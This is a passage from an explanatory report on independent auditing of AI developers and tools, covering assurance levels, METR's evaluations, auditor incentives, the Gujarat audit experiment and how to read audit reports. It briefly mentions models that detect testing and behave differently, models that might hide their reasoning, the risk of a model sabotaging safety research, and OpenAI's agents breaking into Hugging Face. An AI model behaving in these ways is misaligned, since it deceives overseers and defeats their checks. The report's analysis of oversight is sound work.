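> Before we release a model or use it extensively inside the company, our safety committee will review the risk assessment and confirm that the safeguards are adequate.

The reviewer and the developer would have to turn it into something like this:

| Words in the commitment | Control that the reviewer can check | Evidence |
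|---|---|---|
| "a model" | The company assesses the exact version it will use, or records why later changes don't matter | Version numbers in the test logs and the release system |
| "use it extensively" | No more than 50 staff have access before the committee approves | Access logs |
| "review the risk assessment" | Members receive the full assessment at least two working days before they meet | Emails and document history |
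| "confirm that the safeguards are adequate" | The committee records its reasons and any disagreement | Minutes, and separate interviews with members |

Suppose the committee approved a model on 14 May and the company released it on 20 May. The members had received the assessment a week before the meeting, and the minutes give clear reasons for the approval. A reviewer who looked only at the committee's papers would pass the company.

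The access logs show that 640 staff had been using the model since 22 April, more than three weeks before the approval. The version numbers show that the company tested the model on 2 May but kept training it until 9 May, and nobody recorded why the extra week didn't matter. The company met two of the four controls and missed the two that concern what people did with the model.

The developer might object that 640 people out of 5,000 isn't "extensive" use. It is fair to argue this before the review, when neither side knows what the logs contain, but afterwards the company has an obvious reason to prefer a higher threshold. If the two sides agree on 50 in advance, the developer should also put that figure in its published framework, so that readers know what "extensively" means.

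All of these controls concern compliance, so the committee could follow every step and still approve safeguards that a determined amateur could get around. An adequacy reviewer would want to test the safeguards by attacking them, and might also ask why the committee has no outside members.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

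| Level | What the auditor does | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, with some outside testing and limited access to inside information | A starting point for frontier developers in general |
| AAL-2 | Examines the wider company over several months, with more inside information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
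| AAL-3 | Gets deeper access over a longer period and makes stronger checks for deception | A longer-term goal that needs better methods |
| AAL-4 | Verifies the company's claims continuously, in a way that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Confidence strong enough to support an international treaty |

The levels are separate from accountants' reasonable and limited assurance. An accountant could give a reasonable-assurance opinion on a narrow claim, such as how many safety tests a developer ran, in an audit that falls far short of AAL-2.

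Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026 and put the best practice at that time at AAL-1, which fits the short tests that most outside assessors can run. Moving to AAL-2 mostly takes more access, time and money. The top two levels also need technical work, because an auditor has to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses and that there isn't another one elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues' simulations of dishonest developers give some idea of how difficult this is.

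An Illinois audit could approach AAL-2 in breadth, because it covers internal controls, security and the company's own use of its models. Its depth will depend on what developers and auditors agree is "reasonably necessary". One auditor could satisfy the act after three weeks of reading documents, and another after six months of interviews and tests. It would therefore help if auditors stated which level they think they reached and why.

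A higher level would mean only that the auditor had a better chance of finding serious problems, so a buyer shouldn't treat the levels as a safety score. A developer with safe models could pass an AAL-1 audit, and an AAL-2 audit could uncover serious problems.

### What outside assessors have done so far

Most outside work on frontier models has been evaluation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, and private evaluators do similar work. They usually test for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and leave the developer to decide what to do about the results.

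One of the better documented examples is an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR says it had access to the model for four weeks before its release. OpenAI also let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the dangers it had examined.

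That conclusion partly depended on OpenAI's answers. For example, if the company had trained the model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning, the reasoning METR read would have been much weaker evidence. METR couldn't check every answer, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed both facts, so readers can decide how much to trust the result. Under ISAE 3000, a client's right to approve the report would seriously threaten the assessor's independence.

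METR has also reviewed a developer's own risk report, which is closer to an attestation engagement. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, for instance by secretly undermining safety research. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR read the report, asked the company questions and published a review, in which it agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

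METR's review is useful evidence because METR had the expertise to find holes in Anthropic's reasoning and was free to publish its disagreements. But METR relied on information from Anthropic and reviewed only its reasoning about one kind of risk from one model. The review doesn't show that Anthropic followed its whole safety framework, that its model weights were secure, or that later models were equally safe. METR also didn't sign an opinion against criteria that both sides had agreed on in advance. A company that cited the review as "an independent audit of our safety" would be claiming far more than METR concluded.

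The six-day inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face examined a company's internal workings more closely than most evaluations do. But it began after the break-in, and an assessor investigating an incident can learn a lot about one failure without finding out how often the company's other controls fail.

### Time, tests and staff

Charnock and colleagues found that some outside assessors get less than a week with a model before its release. That may be enough time to run existing tests, but not to adapt them to a new kind of model. Assessors who start late also have little influence, because the company may have already announced the launch date. The Illinois audit avoids some of this pressure because it is annual. But a developer may release several models between audits, so the auditor could report a serious weakness in a model months after customers started using it.

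Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will act in normal use.

Staff know things that neither tests nor documents reveal, such as which safety check people routinely skip before a deadline. Illinois protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list doesn't include the auditor. The act also bans retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's summary, but an engineer who tells an auditor that a test was too easy may not be disclosing a violation. The developer can also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. Ideally, the audit contract would state that staff may answer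 the auditor's questions and that the company won't punish them for it.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

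The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the researchers shared or which rule, if any, they broke. A developer has good reasons to control how its secrets are shared, even with a trusted evaluator. But employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, whichever account is right. An auditor at any frontier developer should ask for the written rules on talking to assessors, then ask staff in private whether they understand the rules and feel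 able to use them.

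## Who pays for audits and how payment affects findings

The company being audited usually pays for an AI audit and chooses the auditor, and it often has considerable influence over the audit's scope. Large platforms hire their own auditors under the Digital Services Act, and frontier developers will do the same once an Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028. This arrangement makes the auditor's income depend on a company that may dislike the findings.

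Organisations that assess frontier models have more mixed funding. Brundage and colleagues report that donations and payments from developers generally fund them, and some governments fund their own testing institutes. An employer can also pay for an audit of a vendor's tool, and an insurer could pay for one before offering cover.

### What an audit costs

AI auditors rarely publish their fees. Evaluators of frontier models almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate one at a time. Auditors of large platforms must attach their contracts to their reports under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), but a platform can remove confidential information before publication, so readers may not see the price. It is easier to find out how long audits take:

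| Kind of audit | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| BABL AI's audits, including bias audits of hiring tools | Five to eight weeks | Rarely public |
| AIUC-1 certification of an AI agent | Four to ten weeks, then quarterly retests | Rarely public |
| Digital Services Act audit | Yearly; Google's 2025 audits ended about three months after the period they covered | In the contract, if the platform doesn't redact it |
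| Outside evaluation of a frontier model | Days to a few weeks | Usually confidential |
| Illinois audit of a frontier developer | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Pollution audit of a factory in Gujarat, India, 2009–2010 | Three visits of about a day each | About $480 on average |

The last row comes from an experiment described below. The price in that row was lower than the cost of doing the work properly, so a low quote may not cover an adequate audit.

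Besides the fee, an audit takes up the time of the company's own staff, who have to find records, answer questions and check the draft. A platform under the Digital Services Act must also provide people who can explain its systems and operate test environments for the auditor.

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool pays an auditor $40,000. Two data scientists spend three weeks each on the audit, a product manager spends two weeks, and a lawyer spends one. If a week of staff time costs $4,000, those nine weeks add $36,000, not counting the cost of fixing any problems the audit finds. Another auditor might quote $25,000 but expect the vendor to run all the tests itself. If that takes five more weeks of staff time, the vendor spends $5,000 more in total than it would with the first auditor.

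### How payment can bend a result

Money can affect an auditor's findings even if the auditor isn't corrupt. An auditor who hopes to earn $50,000 a year from a client for ten years has $500,000 of future income at stake in the first report. That is a strong incentive to give the client the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous.

An audit firm that also consults for the vendor could lose that work if its audit is harsh, and some of the New York auditors acknowledged that consulting can pay better than auditing. The firm may also end up judging its own advice. If it told the vendor how to remove bias from the CV tool, a finding that the tool is still biased would embarrass both of them.

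Auditors who have worked with a client for years know its systems, so they waste less time and may notice when something has changed. But they may also accept explanations from people they know that they would have questioned in the first month.

Evaluators who don't charge a fee can still depend on the company because they need its permission to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that could make them lose access.

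A company that controls publication can withhold a bad report or advertise the one good sentence in a mixed report. It can also use an outsider's reputation to promote itself. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). That claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

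Opinion shopping means choosing an auditor because it is likely to reach a favourable conclusion. A company might ask three firms how they would interpret a vague rule and hire the one with the most lenient reading, or replace a firm that has given it a bad report. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warns that platforms may choose auditors according to how demanding the auditors' benchmarks are.

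Opinion shopping is hard to prove. X got better results after it replaced FTI with BDO, which is consistent with opinion shopping, but X may have changed firms because of price or service.

A company that sets the scope of its own audit may get a favorable result even from a strict auditor. For example, if a CV-screening tool treats women fairly for office jobs but unfairly for nursing jobs, the vendor can hire a strict auditor to examine only office jobs, and the audit would miss the unfair treatment in nursing.

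### Why a strict auditor can lose clients

Suppose a certificate would bring the CV tool's vendor $200,000 in extra profit, and the vendor doesn't know whether its tool would pass. Two firms each charge $30,000. The careful firm passes 60% of the tools it examines, and the lenient one passes 95%. If customers accept either certificate, the vendor can expect to gain:

- from the careful firm: 0.60 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $90,000
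- from the lenient firm: 0.95 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $160,000

The careful firm couldn't win this client even if it worked for free, since the vendor's expected gain would still be only $120,000. A vendor that is certain its tool is good has no reason to prefer the careful firm either, because customers treat the two firms' certificates alike. The careful firm therefore has to relax its standards or find other work.

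The vendor may do better with the careful firm if customers can tell the firms apart. If they trust the lenient firm's certificate so little that it brings in only $80,000, the vendor can expect to gain $46,000 from it, which is less than it would gain with the careful firm.

### The HireVue and Pymetrics audits

HireVue and Pymetrics both sold software for assessing job applicants, and both paid for outside audits before any law required them to.

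HireVue, best known for recorded video interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to do an audit. ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made tests for applicants early in their careers, but not its analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism and which HireVue was abandoning. HireVue announced the results in January 2021 and made them sound like good news about its assessments in general. People had to accept the company's terms before they could download the report.

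Accounts of the HireVue audit conflict. Raji and colleagues also note criticism that the company's focus on fairness drew attention away from harder questions, such as whether its product worked.

Pymetrics, which had job applicants play short computer games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether its process enforced the four-fifths guideline for sex and ethnicity, and whether staff could bypass the safeguards by accident or on purpose. The team examined the company's source code and data, and Pymetrics broadly passed.

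The team described its methods in a 2021 academic paper, so the public could read much more about this audit than about HireVue's. But Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, and the audit didn't test whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job.

In both cases, the client influenced which questions the auditors asked, and HireVue also influenced what the public heard about the answers. Neither case shows that an auditor reported something false.

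### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can rarely measure how much payment distorts audits, because they would need to know what each audit should have found. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions.

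The system had sensible rules, but the factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. Factories that reported a payment paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

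The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
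| Repeat measurements | No routine checks | Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers also took repeat measurements, or back-checks, at some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks showed that only 41% did. Auditors had put 73% of the readings just below the limit, where they would look plausible, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range.

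Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. The experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome much of auditors' bias, although other researchers had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

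Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

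Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced most of the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before.

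### What carries over to AI

Most AI auditors face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were not enough there while factories could choose a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements. People now propose similar rules for AI audits, and these probably won't work much better unless someone checks the auditors' work.

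Other parts of the experiment are harder to transfer:

- **Measurement.** The engineers could use the same equipment as the auditor to measure the same pollutant, usually within a couple of weeks. A second auditor could recalculate the CV tool's impact ratio just as easily, but two experts might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate even if both are honest. The company would also have to keep a copy of the version that the first auditor tested.
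- **Choice of auditor.** Random assignment works when any auditor on the list can do the job. A specialist in hiring tools might be useless at a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing.
- **Scope.** The law told auditors in Gujarat what to measure. If an AI company writes the claim under audit, a randomly assigned auditor could report honestly on the wrong question.
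- **Consequences.** The regulator could shut a factory down. An employer in New York can publish a bad bias audit and keep using the tool, so a more truthful audit might change nothing.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers have promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

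An AI regulator could run a similar trial. New York City, for example, could assign auditors at random to half of the employers that use covered hiring tools and have a second team repeat some of the calculations. The city would first need to find out which employers use these tools.

### Evidence from credit ratings and financial audits

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. In one, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

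Griffin and Tang (2011) provide useful evidence because they compared two teams within the same agency that worked on its ratings of bundled loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

Governments have usually responded to such conflicts by regulating auditors while still letting clients pay them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 US law created a body to oversee financial auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they would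 be paid regardless of the rating they gave.

Reputation gives auditors some reason to be strict, because few clients will pay a firm known for worthless opinions. Duflo and colleagues found signs of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect the effect to be stronger in markets with a few large firms, but conclude from recent American history that reputation alone doesn't keep reports reliable.

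### Other ways to pay

The table compares seven ways to fund AI audits. The ratings are judgements, since hardly anyone has tested these models on AI.

| Who pays or appoints | Independence | Skill | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Weak unless strict rules apply | Can hire specialists | Grows with demand | Falls on the company; competition can push quality down |
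| Regulator assigns the auditor | Strong, because the company can't replace the auditor | Depends on who is on the list | Needs a regulator with staff to run it | The fee, plus administration and repeat checks |
| Industry levy | Strong if an independent body spends the money | Can pay for specialists | Steady once set up | Shared, so careful companies help pay for risky ones |
| State auditor | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit, but can handle state secrets | Limited by budget and staff | Falls on taxpayers, or on industry through fees |
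| Philanthropy | No client to please, but donors have aims of their own | Strong in a few subjects | Small and unpredictable | Falls on donors |
| Customer | On the customer's side | Varies, and the vendor must grant access | Wasteful if every customer orders its own | Falls on the customer |
| Insurer | Wants to measure risk accurately, but only for losses it covers | Could build up over time | Limited by how many companies buy cover | Included in the premium |

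Britain's Online Safety Act uses a version of the second model. The regulator, Ofcom, can require a "skilled person's report" on an online service, and either picks the expert or approves the company's choice. Terzis and colleagues note that Ofcom expects to reserve these reports for more serious cases, so they do not replace regular audits.

The EU already charges the largest online platforms and search engines a yearly supervisory fee, payable to the European Commission, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The fee funds the Commission's own supervision, and the platforms pay their auditors separately. A similar EU fee could presumably fund a central pool for paying auditors, like the one the researchers used in Gujarat.

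*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, and mistakes could seriously hurt outsiders. For example, the aviation regulator is closely involved at every stage. Radio devices, by contrast, are checked by private firms, and the government mainly checks those firms.

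Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that government bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle most governance and security audits under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, funded by taxes and industry fees. The study shows who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it.

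Government auditors can be independent and still miss important problems. Raji and colleagues point out that for years the US standards institute, NIST, tested facial-recognition systems without measuring how accuracy differed between ethnic groups. NIST began measuring this after outside researchers drew attention to the problem. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, has largely relied on companies' own limited data to assess medical devices that use AI.

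Insurers look promising as payers for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that covers a vendor against discrimination lawsuits cares about applicants who might sue, and many rejected applicants never find out that software was involved. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a specific model because there is little evidence.

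### Who funds the evaluators

The organisations best known for assessing frontier AI don't fit neatly into a single row of the table.

METR has said that it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. It still needs the companies to give it access. Brundage and colleagues estimate METR's staff at between 21 and 50 people, and that of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20.

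AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers and plans to run some pilot audits itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists its funders, including the foundation Coefficient Giving, the non-profit Fathom, several individuals, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides more than half of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

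Another of AVERI's donors is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1, which would benefit if more companies had to buy audits. Readers should know about this interest when AVERI recommends more auditing, though it doesn't make AVERI's research wrong. They can use Brundage's list to judge this for themselves.

Government institutes have the most secure funding. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has to please a client to pay its staff. But they test models under voluntary agreements, so a developer unhappy with a harsh report could stop cooperating. Political priorities may also affect which risks they study.

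### Independence rules in the Digital Services Act

The EU lets platforms choose and pay their auditors but restricts whom they can hire. The text of Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets three main limits:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it.
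- The same auditor can't do these audits for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee can't depend on the result.

Under the Commission's more detailed rules, a platform can't hire an auditor that has helped develop its internal controls or assessed its compliance with the act for internal purposes, even if the firm ran only a one-off test of content moderation. The platform must check this before it signs a contract. It also can't use contract terms or incentives to influence the auditor's methods, tests or conclusions.

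These rules deal quite well with consulting and with openly buying a result. They do much less about repeat business, since a platform can replace its auditor after a bad report. An auditor that keeps its client happy can expect ten years of fees, compared with a limit of three years in Gujarat.

An audit firm can also keep auditing the platform's financial accounts. Terzis and colleagues found that the sentence allowing this was not in the Commission's first draft, and they read it as an invitation to Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2017, 497 of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 used one of these firms. Terzis and colleagues ask whether such a firm would hesitate to criticise the recommender system of a company whose accounts it also audits. The question is fair, but they had no finished audits to examine when they wrote the paper.

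Payment can also affect findings when auditors use subcontractors. An accountancy firm may hire a small specialist to test an algorithm, and the specialist will want to be hired again. If the specialist finds something serious, the accountancy firm decides how prominently to report it.

The platform also supplies the benchmarks that auditors base their criteria on. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark should be tougher, the Commission's rules call for a conclusion of "positive with comments". A platform can therefore set an easy benchmark and get a favourable conclusion even if the auditor's report says the benchmark is too easy.

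### The case for letting companies pay

Having companies pay for their own audits has practical advantages. The business that creates a risk pays to check it, and audits don't have to wait for a government to find money or staff. Companies can hire a firm that understands their product, and private auditors can often expand faster than a public body. Stein and colleagues accept that private firms may be more efficient and flexible, even though public bodies are more independent. A state auditor with 20 employees and 500 companies to examine would leave most of them unaudited.

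Other funding arrangements also create conflicts of interest. Customers want low prices, donors have causes to advance, and governments may want to protect a favored domestic company. An auditor paid under clear rules by the company it audits may be easier to judge than one with several funders and no stated policy.

Lam and colleagues would allow company-paid audits with rigorous safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues ask for public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make opinion shopping harder, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. A company that wants outsiders to believe its audit doesn't have to wait for a law. It could put terms like these in the contract:

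- The company pays most of the fee before it sees the draft findings.
- The appointment lasts three years, and the company publishes its reasons if it ends the contract early.
- The auditor's own summary appears on an agreed date, whatever the result.
- The report lists any other work the auditor does for the company and the share of the auditor's income that comes from it.
- A second firm, chosen by someone outside the company, may repeat part of the work without warning.

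Companies would probably resist the last term most because it costs extra and reveals more of their secrets to another outsider. An industry body could spread the cost among its members. If they bought 50 audits a year at $40,000 each, repeating ten of them at half price would add $200,000, or 10%, to the bill.

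## Judging an audit report and the auditor who signed it

Most people who rely on an audit had no say in choosing the auditor or negotiating the contract. The hospital group that wants to buy the CV tool, for instance, gets a finished report from the vendor and has to decide how much to trust it, based on its contents and the firm that signed it.

### Reading a report in order

This invented report is much shorter than a real one but has the usual parts:

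> To the directors of the vendor: We examined the vendor's statement that, from 1 January to 30 June 2026, version 4.2 of its tool gave women a score of 70 or more at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Appendix A describes how the rates are calculated. We provide limited assurance. We interviewed four employees, read the bias test and recalculated the rates from the vendor's summary spreadsheet. We did not examine hospitals that set their own cut-off. We found two errors, which the vendor corrected. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the statement is materially misstated. This report is dated 15 September 2026.

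The hospital group reads this in December. It interviews only applicants who score 85 or more.

The report is addressed to the vendor's directors, so the hospital group may not be one of its intended users. The group can still read it, but may have no claim against the audit firm if the auditor was careless.

The audit covers version 4.2 from January to June. If the vendor now sells version 4.4, the group needs to know what changed. The audit period matters more than the signing date, because a report signed in September can describe software nobody has used since June.

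The criteria are in an appendix. Without it, the group can't tell how the vendor counted people who applied twice or didn't state their sex.

The auditor gave limited assurance, the lower of the two levels, so "nothing has come to our attention" may mean only that it found no problems in a short check.

The description of the auditor's work deserves the most careful reading, especially its verbs. "We asked" and "we read" describe weaker evidence than "we recalculated from the original records". This auditor recalculated from the vendor's summary spreadsheet, which would reveal a division error but not a group of applicants missing from it.

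The exclusion is the most serious problem for this hospital group, because the auditor left out hospitals that set their own cut-off, as this group does. The two corrected errors are harder to interpret. A mistyped formula is easy to fix, but if the vendor matched applicants with the wrong sex, there could be more mistakes of the same kind. The group should ask what caused the two errors.

The opinion is favourable, and the auditor may have done everything the contract required. But the opinion covers a different cut-off and possibly a different version of the tool, so the group still doesn't know how the tool would treat its own applicants.

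### The four opinions

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can reach four kinds of conclusion. The choice depends on whether any problem is an error or missing evidence, and on whether it is pervasive, meaning it affects too much of the subject for a single exception to describe fairly.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, or "unmodified" | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material error | "In our opinion, the vendor's statement is correct in all material respects." |
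| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it is confined to one part | "Except for March, for which the vendor had deleted the logs, the statement is correct in all material respects." |
| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | "The statement is not correct. Women's rate was below 80% of men's in five of the six months." |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could hide material and pervasive errors | "The vendor did not give us the applicants' records, so we express no opinion." |

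A disclaimer means the auditor gave no opinion, so it is neither a pass nor a mild failure. KPMG, for example, declined to give an opinion on part of TikTok's compliance, which left readers knowing little more about that part than before.

An auditor can issue a clean opinion even when the system's results are bad. If a vendor states that its tool recommends women at 60% of the rate for men, and the auditor confirms the figure, the opinion is clean because the statement is true. Readers should check whether the auditor is vouching for the system or only for the accuracy of the company's report about it.

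Many AI auditors use terms other than "qualified" and "clean" for their opinions. An outcome such as "minor remediations" could correspond to a qualified opinion or to a clean one with some advice attached, so a reader may have to ask which it is.

### What "material" means for an AI system

An error is material if it could reasonably change a decision that readers base on the report. Financial auditors often start with a percentage of profit or revenue. AI systems have no equivalent figure, so the auditor has to consider what readers will do with the result.

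Suppose the hospital group will buy the tool only if women's rate is at least 80% of men's. If the vendor reports 95% and the true figure is 90%, the report is off by five percentage points, but the group would buy the tool either way. An error of only two points, such as reporting 81% when the true figure is 79%, would lead the group to buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

The kind of error matters as well as the error rate. An auditor who accepted any error rate up to 1% would pass a chatbot for nurses that misspells a drug's name in one answer out of 100, which is a nuisance. That auditor would also pass one that recommends a lethal dose in one answer out of 10,000, which at 2,000 answers a day would happen about every five days.

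Materiality is harder to judge when a system's answers vary. Suppose an auditor runs the same CVs through a tool ten times, and the ratio of women's rate to men's ranges from 0.77 to 0.84, with an average of 0.81. A claim of "at least 80%" is true of the average but false of some runs. Brown says assurance standards haven't settled this question for AI. The parties can avoid the argument by stating in the criteria whether the claim applies to the average or to every run.

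### Why a report ages

*The EU AI Act Has Teeth Now Comes the Hard Part*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that the system an auditor assessed six months ago may not be the one running today. Companies update their software, connect new tools to it and give AI agents more permissions. A supplier can also replace the model a product runs on while the vendor's own code stays the same.

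An unchanged tool can produce different results when the people it assesses change. Suppose the CV tool advances 35% of applicants with domestic qualifications and 10% of those with foreign ones, and treats men and women alike within each group. During the audit, a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women have foreign qualifications, so both sexes advance at a rate of 30%. The next year, a recruitment campaign abroad raises the share among women to half. The women's rate falls to 22.5%, which is 75% of the men's rate, and the tool would now fail a test that it passed during the audit.

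Uses change too. The hospital group might raise its cut-off, or start screening porters with a tool that the vendor had audited for nurses.

The vendor and its customers should agree in advance on what will trigger a new audit, because afterwards the vendor has a reason to call any change minor. For the CV tool, the triggers might be:

- a new version of the tool, or of a supplier's model inside it
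- a new cut-off or a new kind of job
- a large shift in who applies, such as a doubling of the share with foreign qualifications
- a serious incident, or several complaints about the same thing
- a change in the law or the criteria
- a year without any of these, in case somebody missed one

For an AI agent, the list should include permission to take a new kind of action. Many of these changes would justify only a partial audit, in which the auditor reruns the affected tests and confirms that the rest of the system has not changed.

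### What continuous monitoring adds

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, complained in a 2026 letter that banks, insurers and pension funds relied on samples and one-off checks of AI models that change over time, and that few monitored them continuously. *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026) discusses the letter alongside a technical specification that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026.

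Under the ETSI method, a company lists the requirements its system must meet and translates them into measurements with thresholds. Software then repeatedly collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's compliance status. The company can use the results to assess itself or have an outside body review them. It can also hold what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which a certifier renews or withdraws as new evidence comes in.

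Monitoring could have caught the effect of the recruitment campaign within weeks, while a yearly audit might have taken many months. But frequent measurements of small groups produce false alarms. If 40 men and 30 women apply each month and the tool's true rate is 25% for both, women's measured rate will fall below 80% of men's in roughly three months out of ten by chance. Investigating every alarm will waste a lot of the company's time, but it may miss a real problem if it learns to ignore them.

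Monitoring also can't find a harm that nobody chose to measure. If the software tracks only men's and women's rates, it won't detect an update that stops blind applicants from completing the form. And if the vendor sets the alarm at 60% rather than 80%, the dashboard may show no warnings all year.

A person therefore has to judge the measurements and thresholds, and ETSI requires a formal review of them before the automated cycle begins and after significant changes. Brown calls this the "bootstrapping problem": one unchecked system can't be used to validate another, so someone independent must examine the monitor. Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* puts more weight on monitoring, because periodic tests and interviews lose much of their value, it argues, when agents make thousands of decisions a day. Deloitte sells assurance, and Brown's argument supports demand for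 audits like BABL AI's, but a company probably needs both monitoring and independent review.

### Four kinds of auditor

A buyer may receive reports from four kinds of firm, each with different strengths. The table describes tendencies, and some firms fit more than one row.

| Kind of firm | Usually does well | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
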